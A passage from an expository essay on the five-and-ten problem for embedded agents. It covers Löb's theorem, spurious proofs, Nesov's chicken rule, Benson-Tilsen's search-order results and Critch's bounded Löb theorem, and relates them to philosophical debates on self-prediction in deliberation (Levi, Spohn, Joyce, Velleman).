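The theorem requires □P → P to be *provable* in the system, not just true. *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem* has a puzzle about this difference. Someone who misremembers the theorem as "if □P → P, then P" can derive that every statement without a proof is true, and hence that 2 = 1. In the case of the two bills, then, the system has to be able to prove from the two programs' code that a proof of P would make P true.

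### From the code to the five

Let P be the sentence "if the agent takes 5 it gets 5, and if it takes 10 it gets 0". This is one of the sentences the agent looks for, with x = 5 and y = 0.

| Step | Claim | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | P is provable. | An assumption, for now |
| 2 | The agent finds a proof of P. | The agent's code, if the search runs for long enough |
| 3 | The agent takes 5. | The agent's code, since 5 > 0 |
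| 4 | The agent gets 5, so the first half of P is true. | The universe's code |
| 5 | The agent does not take 10, so the second half of P is true. | A program returns only one value, and an "if" sentence with a false condition is true |
| 6 | P is true. | Steps 4 and 5 |
| 7 | The system proves □P → P. | It can carry out steps 1 to 6 itself, because they use only the code and logic |
| 8 | P is provable. | Löb's theorem |
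| 9 | The agent takes 5. | Steps 2 and 3, now without the assumption |

Step 5 depends on reading "if" as logicians do. The agent's code uses that reading, even though one may object to it.

In this universe, P is true exactly when the agent takes the five. If it takes the five, both halves of P hold. If it takes the ten, it gets 10, and the second half is false. So the agent has in effect proved that it will take the five, based only on the fact that proving it would make it happen.

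The agent can also easily prove that the five pays 5 and the ten pays 10, but in that sentence x is smaller than y, so the code does nothing with it. The two theorems don't contradict each other. Together they imply that an agent who took the ten would get both 0 and 10, and hence that the agent does not take the ten, which is true. A *spurious proof* is a valid proof that an act has a bad outcome, where the conclusion holds only because the agent finds the proof and therefore does not perform the act. An agent that checks the proof again will find nothing wrong with it, which is why Demski and Garrabrant call the error stable.

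### How the problem came to light

Slepnev's 2010 program did not have this fault, at least for the two bills. It chooses the act with the largest payoff it can prove, so a proof that the ten pays 0 does no harm as long as the program can also prove that the ten pays 10. Slepnev argued that false assumptions could not mislead the program. If it could derive a contradiction from the assumption that it performs some act, it could also derive an enormous payoff for that act. It would then perform the act, which would show that the axioms of arithmetic were inconsistent. This protects the program from estimates that are too high, but not from estimates that are too low.

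A reader noticed this in the comments on *What a reduction of “could” could look like*. Suppose a world pays 1000 for act 1 and 5 for act 2, and an agent relies on an outside source for the probabilities of mathematical statements. The source assigns 99% to "act 1 pays 1" and 99% to "act 2 pays 5". The agent performs act 2, and both statements turn out to be true, the first only because the agent never performs act 1. Counting the false statements that such a source rates as likely is therefore no use as a check on it.

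By December 2011 Slepnev had stated the general difficulty in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*. In a computable universe, absurd "if" sentences about an act the agent does not perform are provable as well as true. The same post reported a repair by Vladimir Nesov, before anyone had built an agent that needed it. His chicken rule tells an agent to perform any act it proves it will not perform. Slepnev used the rule again on 20 March 2012 in *A model of UDT without proof limits*, where the world pays 5 for one act and 10 for anything else.

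Slepnev published such an agent five days later. Instead of searching for proofs, it receives one from another program, Q, that some act is best, and performs the act if the proof is valid. (In Slepnev's first attempt, the sentence to be proved contained its own proof, so the proof would have had to be longer than itself. Referring to "whatever Q returns" solves this.) Q goes through all possible proofs until it finds one showing that act 1 pays 5 and anything else pays at most 5. If such a proof exists, Q finds it and the agent performs act 1, so the claim is true. Löb's theorem then implies that such a proof exists.

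Nesov commented on *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* that Q differs from a normal search only in ignoring unwanted proofs. He called this "motivated skepticism" and was struck that it is enough to make the unwelcome claim true. An adviser who offers only valid arguments could still persuade such an agent to do anything.

Fallenstein's 2013 note refers to "what is called" the 5-and-10 problem, so the name was already in use. The note explains which agents escape the problem and describes another kind, the *meliorizer*, that does not. A meliorizer has a fallback act and performs it unless it can prove, within a time limit, that some other act is better. If the fallback is to take the ten dollars, Slepnev's construction can be adapted to make the meliorizer take the five.

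### The default and the order of the search

Demski and Garrabrant admit that they "slightly cheated" by treating the two options differently. Their agent takes the five if it finds a proof that the five is better, and otherwise takes the ten. It ends up with the five only because of this difference. If the five were the default, the agent would look for a proof that the ten is better, find the ordinary one, and take the ten.

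But the default is less of a cheat than it seems. The agent in the example is a meliorizer, which keeps the best plan it has and departs from it only when it can prove that another is better. Fallenstein had a good reason to be interested in such agents. Realistic agents usually can't find the best possible act, let alone prove that it is the best, so this is a sensible way for them to choose. A careful designer would give the agent a good fallback, and a spurious proof can make the agent abandon it.

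But if we remove it, the agent looks for any proof about what both bills pay and acts on the first one it finds. Step 2 of the derivation no longer follows, because even if P is provable, the agent may find the ordinary proof first and take the ten. Slepnev made this reply when a commenter tried to get the same result from an agent that does its own searching. Demski and Garrabrant agree that the outcome then depends on the order of the search.

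*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) works out the dependence exactly for one type of agent. For each act, the agent goes down a list of possible payoffs and records the first one that the act can be proved to yield. It checks what is provable using an imaginary device called an oracle, so it never runs out of time. Then it performs the act with the highest recorded payoff.

Benson-Tilsen proves that the agent always records either an act's true payoff or the first payoff on its list. If the system can prove a wrong payoff for an act, it can also prove that the agent does not perform that act. It can then prove every sentence of the form "if the agent performs this act, the payoff is x", so the agent records the first payoff on its list.

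In the two-bill problem, the possible payoffs are 0, 5 and 10, and ties go to the ten. The first entries on the two lists can therefore combine in nine ways. By Benson-Tilsen's theorem, the agent takes the five in two of them, when the list for the ten begins with 0 and the list for the five begins with 5 or 10. In the other seven it takes the ten, though not always for a good reason. If both lists begin with 0, it takes the ten after recording that the five pays nothing.

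This happens only if the agent knows the order of its own search. Otherwise it could not infer "I will find it first" from "a proof exists". If it could always make that inference, the same argument would show that it also takes the ten, and arithmetic would be inconsistent. To guarantee the best act whatever the true payoffs are, every list must begin with the highest possible payoff, which has the same effect as the chicken rule.

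A more natural idea is to look for short proofs first. It takes only a line or two to prove that the universe pays 10 to an agent that takes the ten, so an agent that starts with the shortest proofs will find this quickly and take it. Demski and Garrabrant accept this for their simple universe. But spurious proofs can also be short, and they hardly get longer when the universe becomes more complicated. In an example Slepnev had given, the world program runs a long and pointless calculation just before it pays out the 10. An ordinary proof that the ten pays 10 has to work through the calculation. The spurious proof can skip it, because it only needs the agent never to reach that part of the program. If the calculation is long enough, the spurious proof is shorter, and an agent that prefers short proofs takes the five even though no one has planted a malicious program like Q.

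Scott Garrabrant had also informally conjectured a link between the length of proofs and what would really follow from an act. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes an agent that chooses between two acts. Act 1 pays 10 if Peano Arithmetic is consistent and 0 otherwise. Act 2 pays 5. The agent performs act 1 only if Peano Arithmetic proves that act 1 pays 10.

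Almost everyone thinks that Peano Arithmetic is consistent, so act 1 seems to be worth 10. But suppose the agent performs act 1. Then Peano Arithmetic proves that act 1 pays 10, and it can also verify that the agent performs act 1. It therefore proves that the payoff is 10, and so that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a system of this kind can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent, in which case the payoff is 0. This short argument proves that act 1 pays 0, so the agent performs act 2 and gets 5. The post argues that we should trust our intuition about act 1 over the proof.

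### Proofs of limited length

Ordinary provability puts no limit on the length of a proof, but any real program has to stop searching at some point, and it has no oracle to consult. Perhaps a program with limited time would never find the spurious proof.

Critch's paper is about programs with such limits. He measures a proof's length in symbols rather than lines, because a proof with only three lines can still be too long for any computer to store. His main example, FairBot, plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against another program whose code it can read. If both players cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. FairBot looks for a proof of fewer than *k* symbols that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

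When FairBot plays a copy of itself, both programs cooperate if *k* is large enough. A proof that they cooperate would make them cooperate, and a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length implies that they therefore do. The result is easy to get wrong because each program seems to be waiting for the other to go first, which suggests that both will fail to find a proof and defect. Critch reports that he has seen dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists try to predict the outcome without a hint, and that all of them got it wrong at first.

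In that version, p(*k*) is a statement with a number *k* in it. Suppose the system proves, for every *k*, that if p(*k*) has a proof of at most f(*k*) symbols then p(*k*) is true. Then, if f grows fast enough, p(*k*) is true for every *k* above some threshold, and the system proves this.

The theorem applies to the choice between the two bills if p(*k*) is the sentence P for an agent that examines every proof of up to *k* symbols. A proof of P within that limit would lead the agent to take the five and so make P true, as in steps 1 to 6. P is therefore true whenever *k* is above the theorem's threshold, and since P is true only if the agent takes the five, the agent takes it. Limiting the length of the proofs prevents this only if the limit is low.

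The theorem as Critch states it gives no figure for the threshold. A program that checks every string of symbols needs exponentially more time as *k* grows, so it might never find the spurious proof. Slepnev raised this problem about Q, and asked whether Q could instead write the proof directly by following the steps of Löb's theorem. A commenter sketched a way to do it, and the table above already gives most of the proof. Writing the proof directly seems the more relevant case, because a capable reasoner wouldn't prove things by trying every string.

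### Logics of belief without Löb's theorem

One could also try to prevent the agent from using Löb's theorem at all. In *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, Ahrenbach (2024) describes two logics of knowledge and belief that don't allow the theorem to be derived. He argues more generally that the standard logics of belief become inconsistent when they describe agents who can think about sentences like S.

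Read □ as "she believes that". The proof of Löb's theorem then needs four things:

- There are sentences that refer to themselves, like S.
- If she believes a conditional and believes its condition, she believes what follows.
- She believes everything that the logic itself proves.
- If she believes something, she believes that she believes it. Philosophers call this *positive introspection*.

The usual logic of belief has the last three, and it adds that she never believes a contradiction. So she believes that she never believes a contradiction, and it follows trivially that she believes "if I believe a contradiction, then it is true". By Löb's theorem, she then believes the contradiction.

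Ahrenbach keeps self-reference, arguing that people are capable of it and advanced artificial agents will be too, and gives up positive introspection. He also has to give up negative introspection, because it would let positive introspection back in. Negative introspection is the principle that if an agent does not believe something, she believes that she does not believe it. He replaces it with a weaker condition. In one logic, an agent believes something only if, for all she believes, she might know it, and in the other, only if, for all she knows, she might know it. An agent of either kind can believe P without believing that she believes it, and can know things without knowing that she knows them.

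Human beings lose little by giving up positive introspection, and Ahrenbach thinks that dropping it makes the logics more realistic. It is harder to see how a program that searches for proofs could do without it, because checking a proof is mechanical, and a system as strong as Peano Arithmetic can always prove that one of its own theorems has a proof. A designer who wanted to drop positive introspection would have to replace proof with some other kind of belief. Ahrenbach contrasts his agents with Critch's, which keep Löb's theorem and give up the general principle that whatever they prove is true. He presents the two approaches as complementary, and leaves open whether his agents would cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma as Critch's do.

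A Löb-safe logic would block step 8 of the derivation, so the agent could no longer reach P in that way. It would not affect steps 2 to 6. If the agent came to believe P in some other way, and its code still made it act on P, it would take the five dollars and P would be true.

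## Being certain what one will do: the point where the problems meet

An agent who is certain that she will take the ten-dollar bill can still work out what taking it is worth. Her credence that she will take it is 1, and so is her credence that she will take it and get ten dollars, so her credence that she will get ten dollars if she takes it is 1/1. For the five-dollar bill, both credences are 0, so the conditional credence is 0/0, the undefined ratio that Demski and Garrabrant describe. She cannot compare the two options because she has a value for only one of them.

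Some forty years earlier, Spohn found a difficulty at the same place in Richard Jeffrey's theory, which philosophers now usually call evidential decision theory. Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, stated the principle that an adequate model of a decision contains no probabilities for acts, and rejected Jeffrey's model because it contains them. Jeffrey treats "she takes the ten" as a proposition like any other, with a probability and a value, and the value of a proposition is an average over the ways it could come true. If the woman at the table thinks it 70% likely that she will take the ten, then "she takes one of the bills" is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 5 = 8.5 to her. Spohn's principle rules out the 0.7, so the 8.5 can't be calculated.

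That is no great loss, since "one or the other" is not something she can choose. Rabinowicz reports a more serious objection, made by Spohn in 1978, that without P(A), Jeffrey's theory can't form the ratios it needs to value the acts themselves.

So a woman who obeys Spohn's principle has no ratio for either bill, while a woman who is certain of taking the ten has one for the ten but not for the five. In Spohn's account of Jeffrey's theory, the averaging rule applies only to propositions with a probability above 0. The woman who is certain could therefore value the five at 5, or at a million, without breaking the rule. A program that has proved it won't take the five is in much the same position, because every sentence of the form "if it takes the five, it gets x" is then true.

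### Getting a number for the other bill

The weak thesis, as Rabinowicz words it, prevents the division by zero because a deliberator never gives an option a probability of 0. Levi's own version doesn't prevent it. Levi lets an option have probability 0 as long as the agent still regards it as a serious possibility, so the calculation can still produce 0/0, which is undefined.

A positive denominator doesn't guarantee a sensible answer, though. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that almost always takes the left-hand path. It could go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, which would also make it insane and have many other bad consequences. If the chance of this is one in a million, the probability of disaster given that the agent goes right is 0.000001 / 0.000001 = 1, so it keeps left however pleasant the right-hand path may be.

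Rabinowicz suggests leaving a gap instead, and notes that Spohn had suggested the same in 1978. The woman has conditional credences in getting ten dollars if she takes the ten and in getting five dollars if she takes the five, but no credence in taking either bill. Rabinowicz requires only that some credences could fill the gap consistently. If we set her credence in taking the ten at 0.7, her conditional credence in getting ten dollars is 0.7/0.7 = 1, as it should be, and any other number strictly between 0 and 1 would also work. He adds that even this requirement may be too strict if we want to allow credences conditional on an act with probability 0. He would then require the conditional credence to equal the ratio only where the denominator is above 0.

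Such a gap is easy to close by accident. Suppose she thinks she is 90% likely to buy lunch if she takes the ten and 10% likely if she takes the five. Suppose also that she would think it 90% likely that she had taken the ten if she learned that she had bought lunch, and 10% likely if she learned that she hadn't. The only credence in taking the ten that fits all four figures is one half. Rabinowicz gives the two equations behind this and points out that evidential decision theory needs only the credences in consequences given acts and can leave the others undefined.

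Levi uses a similar calculation to argue that Newcomb's problem is not a proper decision problem. In it, a predictor has put money in boxes according to whether it expects the agent to take one box or two. We are told how likely the agent is to take one box given that the predictor expects it. To work out how likely the prediction is given the act, we also need an unconditional probability for the prediction. Together, these probabilities imply a probability for the act. Safety researchers would find Levi's conclusion hard to accept, because much of their work concerns predictors that can read an agent's code.

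Spohn and Levi both accept theories in which nobody has to form the ratio at all. In a model that Peter Fishburn published in 1964, each act f has its own probability function P_f over consequences, and these functions are basic. With V(c) as the value of a consequence c, the expected utility of an act is

U(f) = Σ V(c) × P_f(c)

For the two bills this gives

U(ten) = 10 × P_ten(gets 10) = 10 × 1 = 10

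U(five) = 5 × P_five(gets 5) = 5 × 1 = 5

The agent's credence in taking the five appears in neither line. It could be 0.3, 0 or missing, and she would still take the ten. Spohn considered such models the most natural and satisfactory available, and his 1978 book *Grundlagen der Entscheidungstheorie* presented his own model as essentially an extension of Fishburn's. He saw measurement as their drawback. He compared constructing one probability function from someone's preferences to pulling a rabbit out of a hat, and constructing a whole family of them to pulling out an elephant.

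A programmer can skip that trick and write the functions in directly, but she has to know what to write. Fishburn's formula allows an agent to be certain that taking the ten would get it 0, so that P_ten(gets 0) = 1, and an agent with that belief takes the five. This needn't be a problem for Spohn, because he is describing someone who already has opinions about what each act would bring. An embedded agent has to work out those opinions from a description of the world that includes itself.

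Spohn came close to this difficulty when he considered translating Fishburn's model back into Savage's. Each state of the world would have to be a string of conditionals, one for each act, of the form "if the agent chose this act, that would happen." The program in the five-and-ten problem searches for proofs of sentences of just this form. Spohn thought it better to avoid such conditionals.

His 1978 book also explains why one shouldn't read the "ifs" in a *strategy*, or conditional plan, as logicians do. The plans "the ten if it rains, and the ten if it doesn't" and "the ten if it rains, and the five if it doesn't" should exclude each other. But if it rains and she takes the ten, both come out true, because the second half of each has a false condition and logicians count any such conditional as true. The spurious proof about the ten-dollar bill is valid for the same reason.

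### The chicken rule

Under Nesov's chicken rule, an agent performs any act that it proves it won't perform. The rule changes what the agent does, not how it estimates payoffs, and the agent applies it before looking at any payoffs. Suppose the agent reasons in a sound system, which proves only truths, and can find any proof that exists. Could the system prove that the agent won't take the ten?

1. If there were such a proof, the agent would find it.
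2. By the rule, the agent would then take the ten.
3. The system would have proved something false, which a sound system never does.

So there is no proof that the agent won't take the ten, and by the same argument there is none that it won't take the five. The agent can't prove that it will take the ten either, because it takes only one bill, so this would also prove that it won't take the five. The rule is therefore never triggered, and the agent goes on to the payoffs. The spurious sentence "if it takes the ten, it gets 0" is no longer provable, because together with the ordinary theorem that the ten pays 10, it would imply that the agent doesn't take the ten. The agent proves only the correct payoffs and takes the ten.

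An onlooker who trusts the system can follow this argument and be certain that the agent will take the ten. The agent can't turn the argument into a proof, because the argument depends on the system being sound, and by Gödel's theorem a consistent system of this kind can't prove even its own consistency. Defenders of the crowding-out thesis likewise hold that an observer can predict what a person will do while that person is still deliberating and can't predict it.

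The chicken rule looks very much like the weak thesis written into a program. In Levi's wording, a deliberator must regard every option as compatible with everything she fully believes. If a program's full beliefs are whatever its system proves, the rule guarantees this for every act on the program's list.

The weak thesis, however, is a rule about what to believe, while the chicken rule is about what to do. A woman who followed the chicken rule would take the five as soon as she felt certain that she would leave it, and she would lose five dollars by doing so. The program avoids this loss only because its system is sound. If an unsound system proved that the program wouldn't take the five, the program would take it.

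The rule also allows high confidence, since an agent could obey it and still think the odds were a billion to one against its taking the five. A natural version for credences would have the agent perform any act to which it assigns probability 0. But Benson-Tilsen warns that, in one framework for assigning probabilities to logical sentences, this may only raise the act's probability to an infinitesimal, which is above 0 but smaller than any ordinary positive fraction. Such an agent would satisfy the weak thesis, but few people would call it undecided.

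Demski and Garrabrant mention a stricter rule, under which an agent that is "too sure" of its act does something else. If the agent may never be more than 99% sure of taking the $10, and its credences are accurate, it must take the $5 at least 1% of the time. That costs it at least five cents a choice on average.

The post *Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* argues that an agent can get around the chicken rule through something that accompanies its act. In the example, the agent pictures a number just before taking the bill with that number on it, and at no other time. Scans of the agent's brain might let one prove that it will picture a 5 without first proving which bill it will take. If it took the ten, it would picture a 10 as well as a 5, which is a contradiction, and any payoff for the ten would follow.

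This doesn't seem to work against an agent that can find every proof. If assuming that the agent takes the ten leads to a contradiction, then there is a proof that it doesn't take the ten. The chicken rule would then make the agent take it, so a sound system can't contain such a proof. An agent with a limited search is more vulnerable, since it might prove an absurd payoff for the ten without finding the proof that it won't take the ten. But the two proofs are nearly the same length, so a designer could probably fix this by letting the agent search a little longer for proofs about its acts than for proofs about payoffs.

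The post's wider criticism is that the rule is a "hack" that avoids one contradiction without defining what would follow from an act the agent doesn't perform. This matters when a payoff depends on more than the act, which Benson-Tilsen's model excludes. Suppose the ten pays 10 unless the system can prove that the agent won't take it, in which case it pays 0. A sound system never proves this, so the ten is really worth 10. But to prove that, the system would in effect have to prove its own consistency, which it can't do. It can prove that the agent would take the ten only because of the chicken rule, and would then get 0, so the agent takes the five.

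Benson-Tilsen also worries that the agent seems to be deliberately sabotaging its own self-knowledge, and that an agent able to edit its code might not keep the rule.

### Nothing left to choose, or the wrong bill

In Levi's argument, the woman's certainty removes the five as an option, but she still gets ten dollars. The harm is to the theory of choice, and Levi calls the result "death to any non trivial account of rational choice". In the Löb case, the program becomes certain that it will take the five, and it gets only five dollars.

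The difference is in the source of the certainty. Levi's deliberator has already compared the bills, so she is certain she will take the better one. The program becomes certain through Löb's theorem instead of through a proper comparison.

Demski and Garrabrant give an example of harmless certainty. Someone who knows she will take the ten asks herself what would happen if she took the five, and thinks, "I'd have to be blind!" The prediction is absurd, but it does no harm because it is about the bill she is going to leave. An equally absurd belief about the ten could lead her to take the five instead and lose five dollars.

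Levi's empty choice and the program's bad choice are also connected. If we accept Levi's premise that certainty removes an option, a program that has proved it will take the five no longer has the ten as an option. Taking the five is then its best option because it is the only one, and the rules of rational choice give no grounds for criticizing it. Levi wanted rules that an agent could use to police herself, but the program has none here, where it badly needs them. Someone who agrees with Hájek that an option is whatever the agent is able to do can still say that the program chose badly.

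Rabinowicz asked Spohn for a case in which self-prediction harms the agent, and the program also provides one. But the harm comes from certainty. The program has no intermediate credences about its act, so its failure supports the weak thesis without giving any reason to go on to the strong one.

### Whether a program can suspend belief about its act

Rabinowicz asks how a deliberator could give up an earlier credence about her choice, since she may still have the evidence and remember how she reasoned from it. The problem is harder for a program whose act follows from its code by arithmetic. The program can delete the conclusion, but it can derive it again as long as it believes the premises. To lose the belief permanently, it would have to stop believing either what its code is or some of the arithmetic. An agent that is certain of every logical truth can't even delete the conclusion. The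 chicken rule avoids the problem by changing the code so that the conclusion is no longer provable.

Spohn's idea of an act suggests another way to avoid the problem. An act must be under the agent's complete control, but only relative to a model. Going from here to there is an act if the model leaves out whatever might get in the way. Once the model includes every step, going there no longer counts as an act, because the agent could assign it probabilities given various sequences of steps. By the same reasoning, "takes the ten" could not be an act in a model that included each step of a program's calculation. A programmer who followed Spohn would have to give the agent a coarser model of itself.

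Rabinowicz's milder reading of the crowding-out thesis, on which an agent can predict her act as a believer but not as a chooser, supports the same conclusion. He suggests that separate modules of the mind handle believing and choosing, which would explain how a well-supported credence could seem to disappear at the moment of choice. The philosopher Howard Sobel told him that if someone interrupted a deliberator to ask what she would do, she could find that she already had an opinion. Sobel added that nobody would say the opinion had suddenly appeared, "except for the sake of maintaining an argument".

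A program would have to withhold its prediction of which bill it will take from the part that chooses, and also keep that prediction from affecting its estimates of what each bill pays. The choosing part gets those estimates from the part that forms beliefs. If that part has proved that the agent takes the five, it can also prove that the ten pays nothing, and pass this on as if it were an ordinary fact about the bill.

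Benson-Tilsen mentions a construction that would achieve this. The agent can ask what payoff any program that returns 10 would get, instead of asking what happens if it returns 10 itself. To answer, it can replace itself in the calculation with a one-line program that always returns 10, and find that the payoff is 10. The calculation doesn't use the agent's knowledge of its own code, so that knowledge can't distort the result.

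Benson-Tilsen doesn't adopt this method, because Benson-Tilsen wants to understand agents that can recognize copies of themselves by deduction. Suppose the program plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of itself, with the payoffs from Critch's FairBot example. When the program substitutes a stand-in for itself, the copy's move stays the same whatever the stand-in does. Defecting then yields 1 more than cooperating, whichever move the copy makes, so both programs defect and each gets 1 instead of the 2 it would get if both cooperated.

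## Beliefs about one's own act that make themselves true

The program takes the five because it has proved a sentence that is true only because the program proved it. The philosophers David Velleman and James Joyce think something similar happens whenever a person decides what to do, and they regard it as a normal part of agency.

### How a belief can amount to a decision

According to Holton's lecture notes *Free Will XV*, Velleman holds that an intention to do something is a belief that you will do it as a result of having that very belief. *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom* (Fernandes 2016) explains how a belief could have this effect. Tamsin, for example, is torn between going to bed and staying up to read. Velleman thinks that she, like any agent, has a standing desire, perhaps unconscious, to know what she is doing as she begins to do it. If she comes to believe that she will stay up,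 this desire gives her an extra motive to stay up, which may be enough to make her do it. Believing that she will go to bed would work the same way.

Tamsin could therefore believe either thing and be right. In "Epistemic Freedom" (1989), Velleman defines epistemic freedom as the freedom to affirm any of several incompatible propositions "without risk of being wrong". He thinks we mistake this freedom for a future that is really open. He also holds that she keeps it even if all her evidence together proves that she will go to bed.

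Joyce defended a variant in 2002, in a reply to Levi that Liu and Price quote at length. His self-fulfilling belief is about the decision, not the act. Someone who says "I promise" thereby promises, and similarly, if the woman at the table believes in the course of deliberating that she decides on the ten, she thereby decides on it. Joyce adds that she sees the act as under her control. She is certain that she will take the ten if she decides to, and that she won't if she decides not to. If d stands for "she decides to take the ten", then

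P(ten) = P(ten | d) × P(d) + P(ten | not d) × P(not d) = 1 × P(d) + 0 × P(not d) = P(d)

So if her credence in deciding on the ten is 0.7, her credence in taking it must be 0.7 as well. Joyce concludes that deliberation "mandates" prediction.

In Joyce's model, the more attractive an option looks to her, the more confident she is that she is deciding on it. While the bills seem equally good, she is equally confident of either decision. As she comes to see that the ten is better, she grows more confident that she is deciding on it, and she normally stops deliberating when she reaches certainty. Joyce admits that this would be wishful thinking if the beliefs were not self-fulfilling. Because they are, each increase in her confidence is also evidence for that increase. He agrees with Levi that these probabilities do nothing to justify the act, and like Levi he calls them "epiphenomena". He keeps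 them because he needs them to explain what causes the act.

### Whether Joyce and Levi disagree

Joyce (2007) argues in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?* that deliberating agents are free to believe what they want about their own actions. He calls this the *evidential autonomy thesis*. On this thesis, when an agent who regards herself as free is deliberating about an act, her beliefs about whether she will do it need not match her earlier evidence.

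Liu and Price argue that this is the crowding-out thesis in different words. Ramsey, whom they see as Levi's forerunner, treats beliefs as responses to evidence and intentions as something else. Once the woman forms the intention to take the ten, that intention gives her evidence that she will. Joyce counts the intention as partly a belief, so he has to exempt that belief from the usual rules of evidence. On both views, her record of past mornings doesn't settle what she concludes when she makes up her mind. Liu and Price would go further than Joyce's "need not" and say that a deliberator isn't in a position to follow the evidence about herself, because she is looking at the bills and not at herself, which they call transparency.

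Liu and Price also ask Joyce when this exemption from the evidence begins. Suppose a coin has "The result is heads" written on one side and "The result is tails" on the other. Whichever sentence lands face up makes itself true, but we can still have good evidence beforehand about which one it will be. Self-fulfilment alone therefore doesn't explain why an agent may ignore her evidence before she has decided. Liu and Price think she may ignore it because her reasons for acting produce her credence about the act, so she can't also use that credence as one of those reasons.

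Fernandes opposes merging these views, an idea she finds in Price's earlier work. Suppose someone reliable tells Tamsin that she will go to bed, and she believes it. On Velleman's and Joyce's accounts she can still sensibly deliberate, because she knows that the opposite belief would also come true, and this knowledge makes her free. On Levi's account she can't, because staying up is no longer a serious possibility for her.

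Both comparisons seem right, but they concern different versions of the crowding-out thesis. Joyce accepts the version that Liu and Price defend, which is about where a deliberator's belief about her act comes from. He rejects Levi's weak thesis, since he allows an agent who is certain she has decided one way to become certain she has decided the other way. The program's trouble in the five-and-ten problem comes from certainty, so Joyce's rejection of Levi's thesis matters more there than his agreement with Liu and Price.

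### The same pattern in a proof

Believing is also enough for truth in the Löb case, if we count what the program proves as what it believes. Let P again be the sentence "if the agent takes 5 it gets 5, and if it takes 10 it gets 0". The system proves □P → P because a proof of P would make the program take 5.

Velleman's agent can know that a belief would make itself true and still not hold it. A proof system has no such leeway, because by Löb's theorem, once it proves □P → P it also proves P. This rules out epistemic freedom for anything that believes only what its system proves. Let F be "the agent takes the five" and T be "the agent takes the ten", and suppose that both were provably self-fulfilling:

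1. The system proves □F → F and □T → T.
2. By Löb's theorem, it proves F and it proves T.
3. It can also prove that the agent takes only one bill, so it is inconsistent.

A consistent system can therefore prove at most one of the two beliefs to be self-fulfilling. Which one, if either, depends on the program's code, including its default and search order. This argument does not apply to people if their beliefs lack even one of the features that Löb's theorem requires, such as believing that they believe whatever they believe.

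The beliefs are also about different things. Joyce's deliberator compares the bills to reach a decision, and her belief is about that decision. P is a claim about what both bills pay, and the program uses it to compare them. Joyce keeps the probability of an act out of every calculation of expected utility so that an agent can't treat an act's likelihood as a reason for doing it. No such probability appears in the program's comparison of 5 with 0. But the program's only ground for the 0 is that it won't take the ten, so a prediction of its act has entered the calculation as a payoff.

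Ramsey came close to this point in 1929, in a passage that Liu and Price quote for another purpose. He allowed that "if I do p, q will result" can mean "either not-p or q", which is the interpretation the program uses. But he added that "not-p" is unlike the other things we reason about, because it is "within our power to make true or false" and we are not trying to discover whether it is true. The program, by contrast, establishes "either I don't take the ten or I get 0" by discovering that it doesn't take the ten.

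### Evidence that comes too late

Velleman's critics deny that anyone may form a belief just because it would be true once formed. Fernandes agrees with them and adapts an example from Rae Langton. A boy named Carlo has noticed that he gets whatever he believes Santa will bring him. If he came to expect a toy bear, his mother would find out and buy one, and he would be right. But he has no evidence now that favours a bear over any other toy, and learning that his mother buys whatever he expects doesn't give him any.

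Reaber, in *Rational Feedback*, partly defends Velleman. He finds it hard to see what value the critics' rule serves. It can't be truth or accuracy, since the person who breaks the rule ends up with a true belief. Marušić and Schwenkler, in *Agency and Evidence*, also exempt beliefs about one's own future acts from the demand for evidence, but for a different reason. When you conclude that you will run a marathon, your reasoning is supposed to settle the matter, whereas when you conclude that a politician will enter a race, you are trying to match a fact that doesn't depend on your reasoning. They add that the marathon's difficulty can still prevent you from *knowing* that you will run it.

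The program fully meets the critics' demand, because it has a valid proof of P before it relies on P. It still ends up with five dollars, so the flaw in its reasoning must be something other than going beyond the evidence.

### The two bills again

Suppose the woman at the table has sleepily grabbed the five on nine of the last ten mornings. In Joyce's model she may begin 90% confident that she will decide on the five. Her confidence doesn't change what the bills are worth, because Joyce values an act by what it would cause. She compares 10 with 5, becomes certain that she is deciding on the ten, and takes it. She could still make an ordinary mistake, such as taking the five because she thought the ten was a forgery. But taking the five wouldn't make the ten a forgery, and she could discover her error by having the bill checked.

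For Velleman's account we need to know how much she cares about doing what she expects to do. Suppose it is worth $6 to her:

| | Takes the five | Takes the ten |
|---|---|---|
| Believes she will take the five | 5 + 6 = 11 | 10 |
| Believes she will take the ten | 5 | 10 + 6 = 16 |

Whichever belief she has, she does better by acting on it, so both beliefs are self-fulfilling. If her desires guide her to a belief, she will believe that she will take the ten, and then take it.

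But suppose a friend she trusts predicts that she will take the five, and she believes him and takes it. Fernandes uses a case like this as an objection to Velleman, because a belief based on ordinary evidence makes itself true just as a decision would. The case is also the nearest human counterpart to the spurious proof, since a well-supported belief leads to the worse act. The woman can still correct her belief if she notices that a belief that she will take the ten would also come true, but the program can't, because it accepts only what it can prove. Likewise, Fernandes would not attribute our epistemic freedom to a person whose mind guaranteed that she formed beliefs only on evidence.

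Six dollars is a high value to place on doing what one expects to do. If it is worth only $2 to her, then when she believes she will take the five, taking it is worth $7 and taking the ten is worth $10. She takes the ten, so her belief is false, and she has no epistemic freedom about which bill she will take. Velleman accepts the odd consequence that we can't decide on an act we are already strongly motivated to perform.

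The program proves P and then takes the five. Receiving five dollars is consistent with P, and the program never tests what P implies about the ten, so any correction requires someone to change the code.

### Choosing among fixed points

The forum post *On decision-prediction fixed points* proposes that predicting and deciding are the same for an embedded agent. An agent that models its own thinking well enough goes through the same steps as in deciding, and one that has decided, and doesn't suffer from weakness of will, has thereby predicted its act. The post calls a match between belief and act a *fixed point*. For example, someone who believes she can improve may practise and improve, while someone who thinks she is incompetent may never try. The agent's real decision is then to choose the most effective fixed point.

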